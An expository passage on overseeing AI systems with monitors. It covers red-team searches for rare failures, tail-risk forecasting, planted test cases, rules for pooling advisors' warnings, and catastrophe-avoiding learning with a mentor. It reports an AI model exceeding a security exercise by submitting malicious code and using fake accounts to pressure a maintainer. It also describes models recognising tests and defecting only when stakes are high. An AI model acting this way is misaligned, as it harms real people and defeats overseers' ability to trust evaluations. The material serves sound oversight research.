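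### Searching for failures

The overseer can have another system look for situations in which the AI might do something catastrophic. Christiano proposed this in 2016, in a model where even one real catastrophe counts as total failure. Before each real task, an adversary, or *red team*, invents such situations and a judge labels the results. If the adversary succeeds, the AI trains on that case and the search starts again. The real task begins only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row.

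The judge has to reject implausible situations, because otherwise the adversary could win by proposing a scenario that no system could handle. It also has to recognise catastrophic actions that look harmless. Christiano thinks the judge of a powerful AI must be a team of people and AI systems that is more capable than the AI it judges.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that a guided search can greatly reduce the testing needed to find rare failures. One of their systems controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay upright. After the system had trained on 300,000 episodes, the humanoid fell in about 1 episode in 110,000. The researchers trained a second network to predict which starting positions would lead to a fall. The final system produced too few falls to learn from, so they used data from earlier versions, in which the humanoid fell more often.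 They then sampled many starting positions, tested the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell.

Guided search found a fall in 33 episodes, while random testing took about 110,000. For a simulated racing car, guided search reduced the number of episodes about 200-fold. Retesting from the starting positions that had caused falls in training was less reliable, because a system can learn to handle those positions and still fail from others.

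To estimate how often failures happen, rather than just find one, Uesato and colleagues tested starting positions in proportion to the square root of their predicted risk, then used importance weights to correct for the uneven sampling. A position with a 4% predicted risk gets ten times as many tests as one with a 0.04% risk, although its risk is a hundred times higher. This method estimated the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three in 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing. The reduction in episodes is smaller than when searching for a single failure, because a search can stop at the first failure while an estimate has to cover every kind.

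Their last experiment resembles the overseer's problem. They compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller from different stages of training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so those results could not be used to choose among the 36. Using the guided estimates, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as one chosen at random from the 36.

These were simulators that detected every failure automatically, and the weaker versions failed in ways similar to the final one. An overseer could likewise try training a predictor on the misses of older, weaker monitors. This would help with ordinary blind spots, but not with an advisor that defects only when the stakes are high, if none of the older versions ever did.

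### Estimating a rate without seeing a failure

A language model that answers a thousand questions safely may have come close to a dangerous answer on some of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) measures these near misses by estimating the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour on each test question, even when that probability is too small to show up in ordinary testing. The paper finds that the largest probability in a set of questions grows predictably with the size of the set.

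Suppose the largest probability of a question producing the behaviour is 1 in 10 million among 10 questions, 1 in a million among 100 and 1 in 100,000 among 1,000. If the pattern continues, a million questions would include one with a 1 in 100 chance of producing it. Jones and colleagues made forecasts of this kind for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. They also suggest tracking the largest probability while a model is in use, which would warn an overseer before the first failure.

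The forecast assumes that future questions resemble the test questions. Jones and colleagues hope that this holds for many risks, and list better checks of the fit and estimates of the uncertainty as future work. An overseer most needs the forecast for unfamiliar kinds of action, but it is least trustworthy there because those actions may not follow the pattern at all.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, by the Alignment Research Center, addresses failures so rare that even billions of samples might not contain one. It proposes studying the network's internal structure instead of its outputs. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $0.01^{20} = 10^{-40}$. Independence is a big assumption, because a system that planned a catastrophe would activate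 the features together.

The Center particularly hopes to detect deceptive AIs that recognise almost every test. Such an AI would still have a tiny chance of mistaking a test for reality, which would make its estimated risk much higher than an honest system's. The methods aren't ready for that use, and in the Center's experiments they had not beaten importance sampling.

### Planting cases that look real

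An overseer can also write its own harmful actions and mix them in with the real ones. It knows the right answer for each planted case, so it needs no audit, and it risks no harm if it stops the action before execution. With 100 planted cases, the standard error of the Watchful advisor's miss rate falls from 13 percentage points to 4.

Planted cases also make the losses less heavy-tailed. There are ten times as many of them as real harmful actions, so the overseer should assign a loss of 100 to each planted miss instead of 1,000. The Silent advisor still loses 10,000 in total, but over a hundred misses instead of ten. Its average squared loss drops by a factor of ten, whereas auditing 1% of actions raised it by a factor of a hundred.

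Airports do this with luggage screeners. Software in the X-ray machine occasionally adds the image of a weapon to a bag and then notifies the screener that it was a test. One reason is that people get worse at finding things that rarely appear. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1 in 100 did. In later experiments, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback reduced the misses.

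A test with many planted cases may overstate how well a human overseer does on an ordinary day, when harm is rare. A monitor that judges each action separately may not have this problem, because it can't tell how rare harm has been, but it may recognise that it is being tested.

Suppose an advisor recognises a share $s$ of the planted cases as planted and handles all of those correctly. If it misses a fraction $m$ of real harmful actions, its measured miss rate is $(1-s)m$. An advisor that passes 300 planted cases in a row appears to miss less than 1% of harmful actions. But if it recognised 90% of those cases, its real miss rate could be as high as about 10%, and if it recognised 99%, the result places no useful limit on that rate.

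Two tests show how little a clean result in one setting implies about another. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for sabotage by four models working as coding assistants and confirmed no cases. The AISI incident happened a few months later, when agents were solving a security exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 runs out of 43 in which its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed. The results of the two tests don't conflict, because they covered different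 situations.

After the incident, AISI rebuilt the scenario as a simulation and ran it with several models. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. An overseer would face the same ambiguity with any advisor whose results on planted cases suddenly improved.

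A model that believes it is being tested doesn't always behave better. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

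This suggests that an overseer should treat passes and failures on planted cases differently. A failure counts against an advisor even if the advisor suspected a test, because it may also suspect a test when the action is real. A pass counts for less the easier the case was to recognise as a test.

An overseer can test whether planted cases are recognisable by training a separate classifier to tell planted actions from real ones. If the classifier does no better than chance, the advisor probably can't tell them apart either, although a more capable advisor might notice something the classifier missed. This is a better check than asking the advisor whether a case looks planted, given how far Mythos 5's answers diverged from its actions. Basing planted cases on real incidents with the details changed should make them harder to recognise.

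The overseer can use audits of real actions to check whether the planted cases are realistic. If an advisor misses 5% of planted harm but 20% of the real harm that audits uncover, either it can tell which cases are planted or the planted harm is easier to spot. This comparison is slow, though, because if one action in 1,000 is harmful, random audits of 1% of actions take about a million actions to uncover ten harmful ones.

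## Which weighting rules let a lone warning count?

Audits and planted cases show the overseer which advisors are good, but a good advisor can still have very little weight when its warning is needed. After a long quiet period, advisors that rarely warn hold most of the weight. If one of the others then objects to an action, the overseer has to decide whether that objection alone is enough to stop it.

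The overseer blocks when the combined probability of harm reaches 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. Suppose one advisor, with 2% of the weight, puts that probability at 50% and all the others put it at 1 in 100,000. Whether the overseer blocks depends on how it combines, or *pools*, these probabilities.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging log odds

The *linear pool* is the weighted average of the stated probabilities. Here it is $0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.00001$, or about 1%. That is ten times the threshold, so the overseer blocks the action.

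The *logarithmic pool* averages the logarithms of the odds instead:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \sum_i w_i \ln\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}$$

A forecast of 50% means even odds, and the logarithm of even odds is 0, so including the warning only moves the average log odds 2% closer to 0. The pooled probability is about 0.0013%, and the overseer allows the action.

The next table gives the weight an advisor needs to get an action blocked when all the others report 1 in 100,000. The first row is the Watchful advisor's calibrated warning.

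| The advisor's stated probability | Weight needed, linear pool | Weight needed, logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 3.85% | 2.6% | 56% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 40% |
| 99.9999% | 0.1% | 18% |

There are good arguments for logarithmic pooling, even though it looks like a poor choice for an overseer. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, give the example of one expert who says 0.1% and another who says 50%. The linear pool gives about 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%. The lower figure is more sensible if the first expert is calibrated, because a forecast as confident as 0.1% must then rest on strong evidence, while the second expert seems to know nothing either way.

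They also compare pooling with picking one advisor at random, in proportion to the weights, and using that advisor's forecast. Among all ways of pooling, the logarithmic pool guarantees the largest improvement in logarithmic score over this baseline, whatever the outcome. In the example with the lone warning, it improves the score by 0.014 nats whether or not the action is harmful. The linear pool improves it by only 0.004 nats if the action is harmless but by 6.7 nats if it is harmful. The linear pool therefore has the better expected score when the true chance of harm is above about 0.15%, which is close to the blocking threshold.

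The argument that a 50% forecast contains no evidence also depends on both outcomes being equally likely to begin with. When only 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a calibrated advisor that says 50% has evidence that multiplies the odds of harm by about 1,000. The others have evidence that divides the odds by about 100. If they all share one piece of evidence that is independent of the warning, Bayes' rule gives a 1% chance of harm and the overseer should block the action. If they have two independent pieces between them, the chance falls to 0.01% and the overseer should allow it. The right decision depends on how much independent evidence the majority has, which neither pool takes into account.

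Neyman and Roughgarden's main result is a rule for learning the weights, with expected regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}\log T$ relative to the best fixed weights in hindsight. Those weights are a harder benchmark than the best single advisor. Ignoring constants, though, the bound for ten advisors and 10,000 rounds is over 10,000 nats, while the Watchful advisor's total loss is about 53.

The result also requires every advisor to be calibrated, and Neyman and Roughgarden show why. Suppose the advisor with at least half the weight says an outcome is almost impossible, the other advisor says 50%, and the outcome occurs. The pooled forecast is then also near zero, so the overseer suffers a huge loss. If the second advisor is perfect from then on, the gap between the overseer's total loss and that advisor's can never shrink. The same regret bound still holds if no advisor understates a probability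 by more than a constant factor. The Silent advisor, which states 0, fails even this weaker condition.

One forecast of exactly 0 makes the logarithmic pool 0, however little weight the advisor has. An advisor that always warns could likewise force the pool to 100% by stating 100%. Limiting all forecasts to between 0.0001% and 99.9999% prevents both, and an advisor that always warns then needs 18% of the weight to block anything.

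Suppose the pool contains the Watchful advisor and nine *near-silent* advisors that put the chance of harm at 1 in 100,000 for every action. All ten start with equal weights, and the overseer updates them by Hedge with the logarithmic score. Under logarithmic pooling, the Watchful advisor can't stop the first harmful action even if it flags it, because it has at most 10% of the weight. Flagging a harmful action multiplies its weight relative to each near-silent advisor by 3,850, so its later warnings block actions, including about 20 false alarms per 1,000.

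Linear pooling lets the Watchful advisor block from the start, with the same rate of false alarms. But the advisor's weight falls slowly with each harmless action, and after about 1,500 of them it drops below the 2.6% needed to block. The chance that the first 1,500 actions are all harmless is about 23%.

A constant warner gains little from the linear pool. If it reports 50% every time, it causes six false alarms before its weight is too low to block anything. It can cause more by reporting about 2.5%, because it then loses less weight each time, but the total is still only about 40.

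### Minimum weights

The overseer can prevent the slow loss of weight by setting a floor. With linear pooling, an advisor at a floor of $w$ can get an action blocked by stating a probability $p$ if

$$w\,p > \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

With a floor of 1%, the overseer therefore acts on a lone warning only if it is 10% or more. This excludes the Watchful advisor, whose honest warning is only 3.85%. A good detector of rare harm will often give warnings below 10%, because most of its alarms are false. To act on the Watchful advisor alone, the overseer needs a floor of 2.6%. With a 1% floor, three such advisors must warn together.

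The classic way to maintain a floor is *fixed share*, which Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced for a different purpose. They wanted to do nearly as well as the best sequence of advisors when the best advisor changes a few times during the run. After the usual Hedge update produces a weight $v_i$, the rule takes a small share $\sigma$ of everyone's weight and divides it equally:

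$$w_i^{\text{new}} = (1-\sigma)\,v_i + \frac{\sigma}{K}$$

With a sharing rate of $\sigma$ and $K$ advisors, no advisor's weight can fall below $\sigma/K$. Robinson and Herbster, in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, give the best sharing rate as the number of changes divided by the number of rounds. For one change in 10,000 rounds this is 0.01%, which gives ten advisors a floor of 0.001% each. Even a 100% warning from an advisor at that floor would move the pool by only a hundredth of what is needed.

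Fixed share with its usual setting won't make a lone warning count the first time, so the first harmful action goes through, but it can make the next warning count. If the Watchful advisor's weight has fallen to 0.001% and it then flags a harmful action, its weight rises to about 3.7%, which is enough for its next warning to stop an action.

Raising the floor to 1% takes a sharing rate of 10%, which in effect assumes that the best advisor changes every ten actions. *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) calculates the exact worst-case regret of fixed share. Against the best of ten advisors over 10,000 rounds, it is 3.2 nats at a sharing rate of 0.01% and 945 nats at 10%. The guarantee is therefore useless here at the 10% rate, although an overseer may reasonably care more about the warnings than the guarantee.

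An overseer can also impose the floor directly by raising any lower weight to it and scaling down the rest. In *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012) proved nearly the same regret bound for this method as for fixed share.

In the pool with nine near-silent advisors, the only drawback of a 2.6% floor is the Watchful advisor's 200 false alarms. But if one of the ten always warns, it can state a 50% chance of harm for every action, and the overseer will block all 10,000, including the 9,990 harmless ones. Any floor above 0.1% lets every advisor get all actions blocked, because an advisor can always state 100%. Hedge would normally take away such an advisor's weight, but the floor is meant to prevent that.

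Robinson and Herbster's own rule offers a partial remedy, because an advisor has to earn its floor. Each floor $b_i$ starts at $\sigma/K$ and moves slowly towards a fraction of the advisor's current weight:

$$b_i^{\text{new}} = (1-\theta)\,b_i + \theta\,\sigma\,v_i$$

With $\sigma = 10\%$ and $\theta = 0.001$, a constant warner that reports 50% loses the power to block after about 1,700 actions. The rule was designed to let an advisor that once did well keep a higher floor for a while, so it doesn't help the Watchful advisor during a long quiet start, before it has caught anything. A simpler option is to ration alarms. If an advisor at its floor may block at most 300 of the 10,000 actions, the Watchful advisor can raise all 208 of its alarms, and a constant warner can cause at most 300 false ones.

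### Scoring advisors only when they speak

Another approach lets advisors abstain. Freund, Schapire and colleagues, in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, call such advisors *specialists*. A specialist is "awake" when it gives a forecast and "asleep" otherwise. In their example of sorting news articles into topics, each word can be a specialist that gives a forecast only when it appears in the article. For an overseer, a specialist could be a monitor that can assess payments but not database commands.

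In each round, the overseer pools only the forecasts of the advisors that are awake. After the outcome, it updates their weights as usual, then rescales them so that their combined weight is the same as before the update. Sleeping advisors keep their weights.

Adamskiy and colleagues state that under this rule and the logarithmic score, the overseer's total loss exceeds a given specialist's by at most $\ln K$ over the rounds when that specialist is awake. This guarantee covers only the actions the specialist spoke about, whereas ordinary regret covers the whole run, so a few ignored warnings can disappear among thousands of uneventful actions.

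Suppose the Watchful advisor is awake only when it warns, which is on about 208 actions, 8 of them harmful. Its total loss on these actions is about 34 nats, so with ten advisors the overseer's total loss on them is at most about 36 nats. The overseer allows an action only when the pooled probability of harm is below 0.1%, so each harmful action it allows adds at least 6.9 nats to its loss, compared with 3.3 for the Watchful advisor. If no other advisor ever states more than 3.85%, the overseer can therefore ignore at most two of the eight correct warnings. The ordinary guarantee for Hedge can't establish this limit without also counting the thousands of actions on which nobody warned.

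The score no longer counts the Watchful advisor's two misses, because the advisor was inactive at the time. This is fair to a specialist in payments, but a good record then shows only that the advisor's warnings were sound. The overseer needs other advisors or audits to find out what the specialist overlooks.

A more serious problem arises if every advisor with nothing to report goes to sleep. A lone warner then has all the awake weight, so its 3.85% is the pooled probability and the overseer blocks, as intended. But the update preserves the combined weight of the awake advisors, so a lone warner keeps the same weight whether it was right or wrong. An advisor that always warns would never lose weight for a false alarm, and the overseer would block everything.

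The overseer can fix this by adding a default advisor that states the same low risk, say 0.02%, for every action. Every warning then competes with the default. If the two start with equal weights, the Watchful advisor loses the power to block only after about 99 false alarms in a row, which takes nearly 5,000 harmless actions. A constant warner that states 50% loses that power after ten false alarms. One that states 0.4% causes about 350, because an advisor loses less weight for a false alarm when its forecast is milder.

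Specialists are closely related to fixed share. Adamskiy and colleagues imagine, for every advisor and every round, a copy that sleeps until that round and then repeats whatever the advisor says. Treating all these copies as specialists is the same as using fixed share with a suitable sharing rate. The weight that fixed share returns to an advisor is the weight of the copies that have just woken up, which have no record of old errors.

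### Judging advisors by their worst losses

The rules so far change how the overseer combines or updates weights. The overseer could instead change the measure it judges advisors by. One such measure is *conditional value at risk*, the average of the worst losses (for example, the worst 1%), which financial regulators and investors use to measure exposure to rare disasters.

| Losses included in the average | Silent advisor | Watchful advisor | Advisor that always warns |
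|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Worst 10% | 10 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Worst 1% | 100 | 21 | 1 |
| Worst 0.1% | 1,000 | 201 | 1 |

In the table, focusing on the tail hardly changes the comparison between the Silent and Watchful advisors. The ratio of their losses is 4.5 over all actions and 5 over the worst 0.1%. The tail measure adds little because misses, at a loss of 1,000 each, already dominate the total.

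Conditional value at risk strongly favours the advisor that always warns. That advisor's worst possible loss is 1, so its average over any part of the tail is 1. It beats the Watchful advisor whenever the overseer averages over less than about the worst 22% of losses. It does so without tailoring its forecasts to exploit the rule, yet an overseer that followed it would have 9,990 false alarms. During a quiet start, conditional value at risk has the opposite fault and favours the Silent advisor, as does any measure based on recorded losses.

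There is also a technical obstacle. Hedge works with totals, but the average of the worst 1% isn't a total over rounds, because one new loss can push another out of the worst 1%. The usual solution is a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev. For the worst fraction $s$ of the losses, conditional value at risk equals

$$\min_c \left\{ c + \frac{1}{s}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(\ell_t - c,\,0) \right\}$$

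For the Watchful advisor and the worst 1%, the best $c$ is 1. Its two misses each exceed $c$ by 999, which gives $1 + 100 \times 1{,}998/10{,}000$, or about 21.

Once $c$ is fixed, the expression is an ordinary average over rounds, so the overseer can learn $c$ while learning whom to trust. *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) shows that when the rounds are independent draws from one distribution, average regret on this modified loss limits how far the result is from the best achievable conditional value at risk. But when the overseer looks at the worst 1%, dividing by $s$ turns a miss into a loss of up to 100,000, so bounds based on the largest loss become a hundred times weaker. *Risk-Averse No-Regret Learning in Online Convex Games* (2022) also finds, in games with several learners, that a narrower tail can mean more regret because samples from it are harder to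 get.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, use the formula to adjust how cautious a system is rather than whom it trusts. After each round, their method compares the modified loss with a target and makes the system stricter if the loss was above the target or more permissive if it was below. They tested it on toxic outputs from language models and on investment portfolios. They prove that for any sequence of $T$ bounded losses, conditional value at risk exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$.

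This seems a better use of the idea, because a target stops the system from becoming stricter without limit. But the constant is very large for narrow tails. With losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a tail of 1%, it is about 2,600, so the guarantee doesn't limit the excess at all until the overseer has seen more than 6 million actions.

In *Risk-Sensitive Online Learning*, Even-Dar, Kearns and Wortman proved that no rule can guarantee vanishing regret for either of two other common measures of risk, the Sharpe ratio and the mean-variance criterion, which both weigh average returns against their variability.

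### Acting on the worst credible forecast

The most cautious rule replaces the average with the highest estimate of danger from any advisor. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes an imagined committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which one. If that person is in the minority, a vote can let a harmful action through. But the committee's highest estimate is never below the correct one, so an overseer who used it would never underestimate the danger.

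An overseer that followed the highest estimate of any advisor would block almost everything, so it should listen only to advisors that are still plausible. Bengio and colleagues define the *credible set* as

$$\mathcal{C} = \Bigl\{\, i \;:\; w_i \ge \alpha \sum_{j\,:\,w_j \ge w_i} w_j \Bigr\}$$

An advisor belongs to the set if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and every other advisor the overseer trusts at least as much. The overseer blocks an action if any member of the set puts the probability of harm above 0.1%.

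The guarantee assumes that one advisor's probabilities are the true ones and that the overseer updates weights by Bayes' rule. Let $w^*$ be that advisor's starting weight. If $\alpha < \delta w^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate in the set. With ten advisors that start with equal weight and $\delta = 5\%$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.5%. The lone warner with 2% of the weight is then well inside the set, and its 50% forecast blocks the action.

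If an advisor's probabilities are true, there is at most a 5% chance that Bayes' rule ever cuts its weight to a twentieth of its starting value, because the inverse of the weight doesn't rise on average. A similar proof shows that an unskilled fund has at most a 1 in 20 chance of growing to 20 times the benchmark.

In the pool with nine near-silent advisors, the Watchful advisor leaves the set after about 3,200 harmless actions. The chance of starting with that many harmless actions in a row is about 4%, just within the guarantee's 5% limit. Until it leaves, its warnings block actions, with the usual 20 false alarms per 1,000. The guarantee doesn't prevent misses, though. When the Watchful advisor passes a harmful action with an estimate of 0.02%, that estimate is still the correct probability given the information it had.

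An advisor that always warns can exploit the rule for long only if it gives low probabilities. If it forecasts 50% each time, it leaves the credible set after five false alarms. If it forecasts 0.11%, just over the threshold, it loses weight very slowly because its forecasts are almost as accurate as the base rate. It stays in the set for about 2,000 actions, all of which the overseer blocks, before the Watchful advisor's better record pushes it out. In a linear pool, the same advisor would have almost no effect, because a small weight times 0.11% is far below the threshold.

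Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown average rewards, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a certain level. At small values of $\alpha$, the rule prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every option, so the agent earned little. At values near 1, it rejected too few, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as blocking on the weighted average, sometimes slightly worse and sometimes slightly better. This is modest evidence for the linear pool, at least where the agent learns quickly from every choice. Bengio and colleagues list limiting overcaution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

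The case for the rule is stronger when the danger has never happened before. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent that plans its own actions, with possible models of the world as its advisors. The agent selects models in order of weight, highest first, until they cover more than a share $\beta$ of its belief, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result under those models. It lets a human mentor choose instead if even the best plan might be worthless or if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

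Suppose one model is correct, and another agrees with it about everything except that a certain event $E$ would reduce all future rewards to zero. Until $E$ happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no evidence can separate them. The pessimistic model keeps a constant fraction $c_E$ of the correct model's weight, and the agent goes on avoiding $E$ without anyone having told it that $E$ is bad. If $w$ is the correct model's starting weight, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time on its own is at least

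$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}$$

If $c_E w$ is 1%, the agent needs $\beta = 99.95\%$ to make this probability 95%. The choice of $\beta$ also matters in the simpler case where the lone warner has 2% of the weight. At $\beta = 95\%$ the agent would leave the warner out, because the other nine cover 98%, but at 99% it would include the warner.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. The agent is an idealisation that would take too much computation to build, and it avoids unprecedented good events as readily as bad ones. An advisor can therefore warn an overseer against anything new, and only an audit of the blocked action can prove the advisor wrong.

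### Comparing the rules

In the pool with nine near-silent advisors, every rule that acts on the Watchful advisor's warnings throughout the run has about 200 false alarms, all from that advisor. The rules differ in how long they keep its warnings effective before the first harmful action and in how much damage an advisor that always warns can do. The last column assumes that the always-warning advisor states whatever probability causes the most false alarms.

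| Rule | What it protects against | Harmless actions before the Watchful advisor can no longer block | False alarms from an advisor that always warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool | Overreaction to a poorly informed advisor | It can't block at all until it has caught something | None, if the overseer limits extreme forecasts |
| Linear pool | A confident majority that is wrong | About 1,500 | About 40 |
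| Linear pool with a 2.6% floor | Loss of weight in long quiet periods | No limit | All 9,990 |
| Specialists with a default advisor | Warnings lost among uneventful actions | About 4,900 | About 350 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 1% | Rare, very large losses | It ranks below the Silent advisor from its first false alarm | All 9,990 |
| Credible set, $\alpha = 0.5\%$ | A correct advisor in the minority | About 3,200 | About 2,000 |

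## What if the first catastrophe cannot be undone?

Hedge learns which advisors to trust by watching the others fail, so the overseer has to survive the failures. Take again the ten advisors of whom one is perfect, and an overseer that follows a random advisor among those with a clean record. Suppose the nine flawed advisors make their first errors at different times, and following an advisor into an error ends the run. At the first error the overseer has a 9 in 10 chance of following somebody else, at the next an 8 in 9 chance, and so on. Its chance of surviving all nine is

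$$\frac{9}{10}\times\frac{8}{9}\times\dots\times\frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{10}$$

The overseer would have had the same chance of survival if it had picked one advisor at the start and never looked at a record. Yet no rule for choosing an advisor before seeing the recommendations has lower expected regret in this case. A majority vote among the advisors with clean records would raise the chance of survival to 1 in 2, but only because no two of them err at the same time.

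Average regret can even go to zero while a catastrophe becomes practically certain. Suppose the risk of an irreversible catastrophe in round $t$ is $1/\sqrt{t}$, starting from round 2. Over $T$ rounds the average risk is about $2/\sqrt{T}$, which is 2% for 10,000 rounds and shrinks towards zero. But since $1-x$ is never more than $e^{-x}$, the chance of surviving is

$$\prod_{t=2}^{T}\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt t}\right) \;\le\; e^{-\sum_{t=2}^{T} 1/\sqrt t} \;\le\; e^{\,3-2\sqrt{T}}$$

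which also goes to zero, and much faster. The high risks of the early rounds aren't to blame. Between rounds 10,001 and 20,000 the risk never exceeds 1%, but the chance of getting through all of them is about 1 in $10^{36}$.

Suppose that, in the running example, any missed harmful action ends the run. An overseer that follows the Watchful advisor then has about a 14% chance of completing 10,000 actions. If it follows the Silent advisor, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. An overseer that follows the Watchful advisor can still have zero regret, because that advisor may well be the best of the ten.

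### Multiplying chances instead of adding losses

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore replaces the sum of losses with a product of payoffs. In each round, an agent sees an input $x_t$ and chooses an action $y_t$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance that this action avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs from all rounds is the chance of getting through the whole run without catastrophe.

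The agent may also ask a *mentor*, who shows it the action they would take. If $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$, regret is the mentor's chance of getting through minus the agent's:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

An overseer fits this model if the input is an action that an AI system proposes and the choices are to allow or block it.

The goal is for both total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks to go to zero as the planned run length $T$ grows. Because risk only builds up during a run, an agent that plans for a million rounds has to be more careful in each of them than one that plans for a thousand.

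The agent never sees its payoffs, since a quiet round doesn't reveal how close it came to disaster. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply an old answer to a new input. The assumption that allows this is *local generalization*:

$$\bigl|\mu_t(x,\pi(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi(x'))\bigr| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The left side is the change in risk from copying the mentor's answer for $x'$ when the input is $x$. The right side is the distance between the two inputs times a constant $L$. If $L = 1$ and the inputs are 0.001 apart, copying the old answer adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk.

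Whether this assumption is realistic depends on how the overseer measures distance. A command that empties a test database may differ by one word from a command that empties the live one. If the overseer compares only their text, the two commands are close together, and the assumption holds only if $L$ is enormous. The overseer needs a measure that puts them far apart.

### Why a few questions may not be enough

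Even with local generalization, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that the worst-case regret of any such agent goes to 1, the largest possible value. The mentor in their proof never causes a catastrophe.

The construction draws inputs at random between 0 and 1 and divides that range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other has a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to a small peak in the middle. A separate coin toss decides which action is safe in each section, so the mentor's answer in one section gives no clue about the others.

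With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and $L = 1$, the peak risk of catastrophe is only 1 in 20,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions can learn the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

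No single mistake here is dangerous. There must be far more sections than questions, so that most sections remain unknown, and far fewer sections than rounds, so that the small risks add up.

### When the mentor is predictable enough

The agent can avoid this result if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and they use two measures of how hard the set is to learn.

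The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that doesn't randomise, when some policy in the set is always right. For a set of ten policies it is at most three, by the majority argument for a perfect advisor. The *VC dimension* is the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the set produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers.

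The VC dimension and Littlestone dimension of a set of policies can differ greatly. The set of all policies of the form "block payments above some limit" has VC dimension 1, because no such policy blocks the smaller of two payments and allows the larger. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can always choose a payment between the largest one allowed so far and the smallest one blocked, then declare the learner's answer wrong.

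The positive theorem holds if the Littlestone dimension is finite. It also holds if only the VC dimension is finite, provided the inputs are *smoothed*. With smoothed inputs, the adversary chooses a probability distribution instead of an exact input, and no region may be more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a uniform draw. The adversary then can't aim at the exact gap between two payments. The impossible case breaks both conditions because its VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

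The algorithm combines Hedge with a check for unfamiliar inputs:

1. Replace the set of policies with a finite list that approximates it, and give every policy on the list the same weight.
2. In each round, ask the mentor with a small fixed probability. After an answer, charge a loss of 1 to every policy that would have acted differently, and update the weights with Hedge.
3. Pick a policy. After an answer, pick one that agrees with the mentor, and otherwise draw one according to the weights. Note which action it proposes.
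4. Look through the inputs stored so far for which the mentor chose this same action. If even the nearest is farther away than a threshold, ask the mentor, do what the mentor does, and store the input with the answer.
5. Otherwise take the proposed action.

Hedge limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the familiarity check limits the damage from each departure. With a million rounds, single-number inputs, and $L = 1$, the threshold is 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent departs from the mentor about 100 times, and each departure adds a risk of at most 0.0001, for a total of at most 1%. The agent asks about 100,000 questions.

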